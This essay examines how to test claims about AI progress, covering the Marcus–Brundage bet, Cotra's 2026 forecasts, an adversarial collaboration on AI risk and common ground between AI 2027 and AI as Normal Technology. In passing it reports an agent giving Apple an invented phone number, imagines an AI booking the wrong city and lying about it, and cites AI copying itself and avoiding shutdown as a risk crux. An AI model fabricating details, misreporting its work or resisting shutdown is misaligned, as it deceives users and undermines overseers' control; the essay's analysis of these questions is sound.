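### What a good test needs

Criteria written in advance stop both sides from reinterpreting the result. These criteria can be exact. One task in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* is to unload an ordinary dishwasher and stack the dishes in a cabinet without breaking any, in less than 120% of the average human time. But exact criteria can still measure the wrong thing. The same list includes a score above 80% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which the best models now have little room left to improve.

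They can also make a test easier to game. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) that a benchmark task has to be precisely specified and automatically checkable, and that developers can train a model on any task like that. One answer is to publish the rules for choosing and grading the tasks but keep the tasks secret. Mathematicians did roughly this in 2026, when they gave AI systems problems they had solved but not yet published. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (2026) reports that some attempts cost almost $1,000 and still produced a wrong answer, and that the systems often left out citations. A grader who checked only whether each proof was correct would have missed the cost and the missing citations.

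The choice of judge can change the result too. METR (2025) gave AI agents 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote working code that nobody could easily use as it stood, because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. Much of this code would have passed an automatic checker but not a project maintainer's review. Both sides should therefore agree on the judges before anyone sees the results, and the judges shouldn't know which work came from a machine.

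Without a human comparison group, even a fair score is hard to interpret. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*, Berkeley researchers built an exam from working professionals' assignments to test the prediction that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027. Agents completed about one task in four. That is probably far from human level, but a second professional's score would still be useful for comparison.

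Separating capability from reliability requires repeated trials. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a March 2026 post, describes 19 software tasks that would each take people more than eight hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Even ten successes in a row leave some doubt about reliability, because a system that succeeds 99% of the time is only about eight times as likely to produce them as one that succeeds 80% of the time.

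The two bettors in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* stated how likely they thought a crash was, which bettors seldom do. The first put the probability at about 25% and the second at about 4%. A crash would favour the first bettor's view by about 6 to 1, while no crash would favour the second's only slightly (96% to 75%). The second bettor also said that if he lost, it would mostly be for an incidental reason, such as fraud at one of the three companies whose revenue decides the bet. A loss for that reason would be weak evidence about the market.

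CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, objects to single probabilities because they hide how much of a person's uncertainty is ignorance. If a die has a star on one face, no star on two, and three faces that nobody has looked at, the chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6. A sceptic could likewise give a range, say 5% to 30%. After three passes of the test above, the range would be 77% to 96%, so enough good evidence makes the starting point less important.

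### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Gary Marcus tried to bet against Elon Musk's optimistic claims about AGI in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022). Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed to bet against Marcus on 30 December 2024.

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the terms of a bet between Marcus and Brundage. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Both agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. They left out physical tasks so the bet wouldn't depend on robots. Ten entirely separate systems wouldn't count, though some tailoring to each task is allowed.

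A panel acceptable to both men will decide. The judges may consult anybody and take months to reach a decision. They must rule on what is technically feasible at a modest cost, for example a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task, even if nobody has built the system. The table gives a provisional assessment of each task as of November 2026.

| Task | Level | Apparent state |
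|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including jokes and plot twists, and answer questions without inventing anything | Ordinary adult | Open; success with text doesn't show that a system can follow sound, pictures and timing |
| Do the same for new novels | Ordinary adult | Probably the closest to done |
| Write obituaries of *New York Times* length and quality without unsupported claims | Ordinary adult | Open; invented facts are the main obstacle |
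| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult | Done for some small games, not for complex ones |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | Open; one invented case would spoil a brief |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Expert | Length achieved, freedom from bugs not |
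| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Best in the field | No clear sign |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Best in the field | No clear sign |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries | Best in the field | Disputed |
| Turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Best in the field | Probably close |

Marcus predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of forecasts, judged him correct and said that AI could perhaps pass the reading task. Systems have improved a lot since then, but several of the tasks require near-perfect reliability, which has improved more slowly.

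The coding task shows the problem. Kapoor and colleagues describe how Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had Claude build a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, for about $20,000. It could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but users complained that it failed on "hello world", the first exercise in most programming courses. A browser built by hundreds of OpenAI agents ran to over a million lines and was far from ready for the public. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, by an analyst at Redwood Research, predicts that by the end of 2026 models will succeed half the time on easily checked software tasks that would take a person years. At 90% success, it expects the limit to be tasks that take hours or days. The bet says "reliably", so the second figure is the relevant one, though few human programmers could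 write 10,000 lines without a bug either.

On games, GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are encouraging for Brundage, but the bet covers almost any video game. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that AI struggled to learn from experience on EBR-bench, a test based on a complex board game.

The discovery task will probably cause the most argument. Even if mathematicians confirm the announced proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, judges will have to decide whether a proof can be Nobel-calibre in a subject with no Nobel Prize, and whether it shifted a paradigm. They will also have to decide whether the Riemann proof, which a human mathematician worked on, meets the bet's condition of "little or no human involvement".

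After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof-checking task, Marcus and Brundage limited it to proofs that rely on results already in formal libraries, or close to them, and set the pass mark at 20 papers out of 20. A system would need to succeed on about 96.6% of such papers to have an even chance of passing.

### What the odds say

Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so the bet is worth making on financial grounds only if

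*p* × 2,000 > (1 − *p*) × 20,000,

where *p* is his probability of winning. That requires *p* to be above 20/22, or about 91%. Marcus comes out ahead if the probability is anything below 91%, so the odds reveal almost nothing about what he thinks, and a note on the bet warns readers not to infer his beliefs from them.

Ninety-one per cent is a very confident forecast. Even if AI is certain to do the six easier tasks, Brundage needs two of the last four. If those four are independent and equally likely, each must have a probability of about 69%, including the Pulitzer and the Oscar, to give him a 91% chance. On the prediction site Metaculus, 54 early forecasters collectively gave him a 17% chance in *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. At that probability, his expected loss is over $16,000.

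But the men have also promised to donate the same sums whoever wins, so the result affects only the choice of charity. Someone who meant to give away $20,000 anyway might accept such odds with less than 91% confidence, because if he lost he would give up only the choice of where the money goes. According to the text of the bet, the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence, and that statement is better evidence of his confidence than the money is.

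A bet at moderate odds reveals more about what both people believe. *2025 in AI predictions* also records a 3 to 1 bet between Litt and Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, in which Litt risks three times as much as Besiroglu. Besiroglu wins if within five years AI can produce number theory papers good enough for *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, for at most $100,000 each. Assuming both men want to make money, Besiroglu must put the probability above 25% and Litt below it.

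The Marcus–Brundage bet will also provide stronger evidence if Brundage wins than if Marcus does. A reader of the announcement objected that the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks require far more than AGI, since hardly any human could do them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system near human level would have a 20% chance of doing eight tasks and a weaker system 1%. The likelihood ratio is 20 if Brundage wins, but 0.80/0.99 if Marcus wins, which would lower the optimist's estimate in the earlier example only from 60% to about 55%. A Marcus win would count heavily against Brundage's forecast, but it would not show that AI was far from human level.

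### Predictions for 2026

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, whose earlier model had misjudged the efficiency of AI methods, published predictions on the blog Planned Obsolescence about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. In each of five subjects, she named one task she gave AI about an 80% chance of doing and a harder one she gave it about a 20% chance of doing. She reviewed the predictions on 13 August.

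| Subject | Task given 80% | State in August | Task given 20% | State in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a typical ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not met |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a longer film that could pass for a festival entry | Not met |
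| Designing games | Make a cheap two-hour visual novel | Probably met | Make a very good text game or visual novel | Not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad | Met | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

The olympiad prediction needed no interpretation because several systems got full marks, but the prediction about a mathematics paper was harder to judge. Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports that AI agents had found formally checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, but people told Cotra that the agents couldn't explain their work well enough to write the paper. She had been thinking mainly of the mathematics and considers the prediction beaten in spirit. If the year ended with everything else as it stood in August, counting the visual novel prediction as met and the party prediction as not met, her average Brier score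 would be 0.22 with the paper as a hit and 0.16 with it as a miss. Judging that one prediction would therefore determine whether her score was good or barely better than the 0.25 she would get by answering 50% to everything.

Cotra graded herself, with a lot of help from two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. Fable's first assessment was that the short film had already happened, but the best examples were simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. Fable also assessed that an AI had probably organised a birthday party without anyone documenting it. Sol's assessment differed, and Cotra accepted Sol's. Checking the models' work was sensible, but an independent judge would have been better.

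The *Pokémon* result needs a human comparison group, because nobody timed any ten-year-olds. Fable finished one of the games in about 50 hours, which Cotra thought wasn't far from a typical ten-year-old's time. She added that a child's brain does much more computing, but the original prediction didn't mention computing. The *Slay the Spire 2* task became easier between the posts, changing from matching "a top player" to matching a top player with 50 hours of practice, but agents still failed. One project's agents won six of ten games at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 games two levels higher.

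Cotra concludes that AI has reached these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she expected. She had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI, so she doesn't automatically raise her probabilities for extreme outcomes, such as the 10% she had given to nearly full automation of AI research by the end of 2026. That caution seems right. Organising a wedding, for example, involves weeks of dealing with other people, and nobody can reduce its success to a score.

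### When opponents design the test together

Scientists who disagree sometimes run an adversarial collaboration, in which they design a study together and agree beforehand what each theory predicts. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Isch, Tetlock and Clark surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. Most found the work harder than an ordinary study but thought the result was better. The projects usually led to a more detailed understanding of the problem, with no clear winner. One participant said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a project, so the survey leaves out collaborations that collapsed.

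Cooperation between rivals can also weaken a test. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a study from a collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, warns that looking for experiments on which every theory makes a prediction can lead researchers to test only a side issue. A benchmark that both AI camps accept could also test only a side issue.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on AI risk. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes two groups of 11. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, and the concerned group were all experts. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from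 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments hadn't caused the changes in their forecasts.

The groups also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair by about 1.2 percentage points. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress were weaker cruxes.

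Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main reason they disagreed. Both thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with the sceptics giving this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. But they disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Proof that AI had reached human level would therefore leave most of this dispute unresolved.

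Rational people can disagree for this long if they start with different prior beliefs, as these groups did. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the extinctions that have often followed the arrival of a more intelligent species. Robert Aumann proved that people must end up with the same probability if they start with the same priors and it is common knowledge among them what each now believes and that all are rational, but *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful. The organisers had also recruited people because they disagreed strongly, so one would expect them to change their minds less than a random group would.

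One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds. Relying on other people's judgement may be sensible, but everyone could be waiting for others to change their minds first. The Forecasting Research Institute will be able to score most of the questions in 2030.

### Where the two camps agree

In July 2025, supporters of *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed. They were surprised to find none. That November, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) listed 11 points of agreement. Carlini had brought the two teams together and written the paper's first draft.

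The statement defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything humans can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. Both teams agree that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI exists, and that the world would not be normal if companies built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. They also agreed that by 2027 or 2028 a single system might beat expert humans on most existing benchmarks, possibly including ARC-AGI-3. Ten months later, Astra got a nearly perfect score on that test in one harness. Neither team had ruled this out, so the result, however impressive, barely favors one team's view over the other's.

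They also agreed that even at the end of 2029, AI might not reliably handle a request such as "book me a flight to Paris". A travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure but wouldn't send the customer to London and then lie about it. Because both teams allowed for such failures, seeing them in 2029 wouldn't decide between the teams either. Both expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. If this year's mathematical results hold up, and mathematics counts as science, both teams may have been wrong about that, but a mistake they shared wouldn't be evidence for either team's theory over the other's.

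The *AI 2027* team thinks engineers will fix this unreliability plausibly within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer. This disagreement can be tested. Suppose travel agents book the wrong city once in 1,000 trips. An AI system with the same error rate would have only about a 5% chance of making 3,000 bookings without such a mistake, so 3,000 bookings without one would be good evidence that a system was at least as reliable as the agents. The test would have to involve real customers, ordinary websites and awkward requests.

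Their longer-term predictions are much further apart. In the statement Asterisk published, the median dates for strong AGI were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for their colleague Thomas. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Recursive self-improvement, which Narayanan allows as an exception to his framework, could provide evidence sooner. If AI took over nearly all AI research and progress barely sped up, that would count heavily against *AI 2027*.

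Kapoor and Narayanan have since helped start CRUX, a project whose 17 researchers have differing expectations about AI. It gives agents long tasks in the real world. In the first, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It succeeded, though it lost track of its login details and needed help, and it gave Apple an invented phone number. Building and submitting the app cost about $25, and checking whether Apple had approved it brought the total to about $1,000. One success at one task shows that an agent can do it, but is very little evidence of how reliably it can. Kapoor and colleagues intend such trials as early warnings, and say they aren't suitable for comparing models.

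### Data and definitions

The two camps disagree about definitions and values as well as about what will happen. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* lists six claims by Narayanan and Kapoor that it rejects. Data can test the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that there are strict speed limits on its progress, if both sides first say how slow and how strict. The disagreement over whether "superintelligence" means anything is partly about how to define the word. Whether governments should prepare for distant risks depends on how much people care about those risks as well as on how likely they are.

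Claims about human level also mix questions that measurement can answer with questions it can't. Researchers can measure how often a system completes a given kind of work, what it costs, how bad its mistakes are, and how a group of people does on the same tasks. But no measurement can show whether human level has to include a body, whether the comparison should be with a typical person or the best in each field, or whether failure at a tenth of the tasks is acceptable. Marcus and Brundage settled the question of a body by agreeing to leave out robots, but LeCun needn't accept that.

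People can find out whether they disagree about AI's abilities or about standards by each writing down how likely they think AI is to pass each test on a long list. If their probabilities differ, they disagree about something they can measure or bet on. If their probabilities match but one still says "near" and the other says "far", they are using different standards, and another test won't help. They can then choose a standard that suits the decision they need to make.
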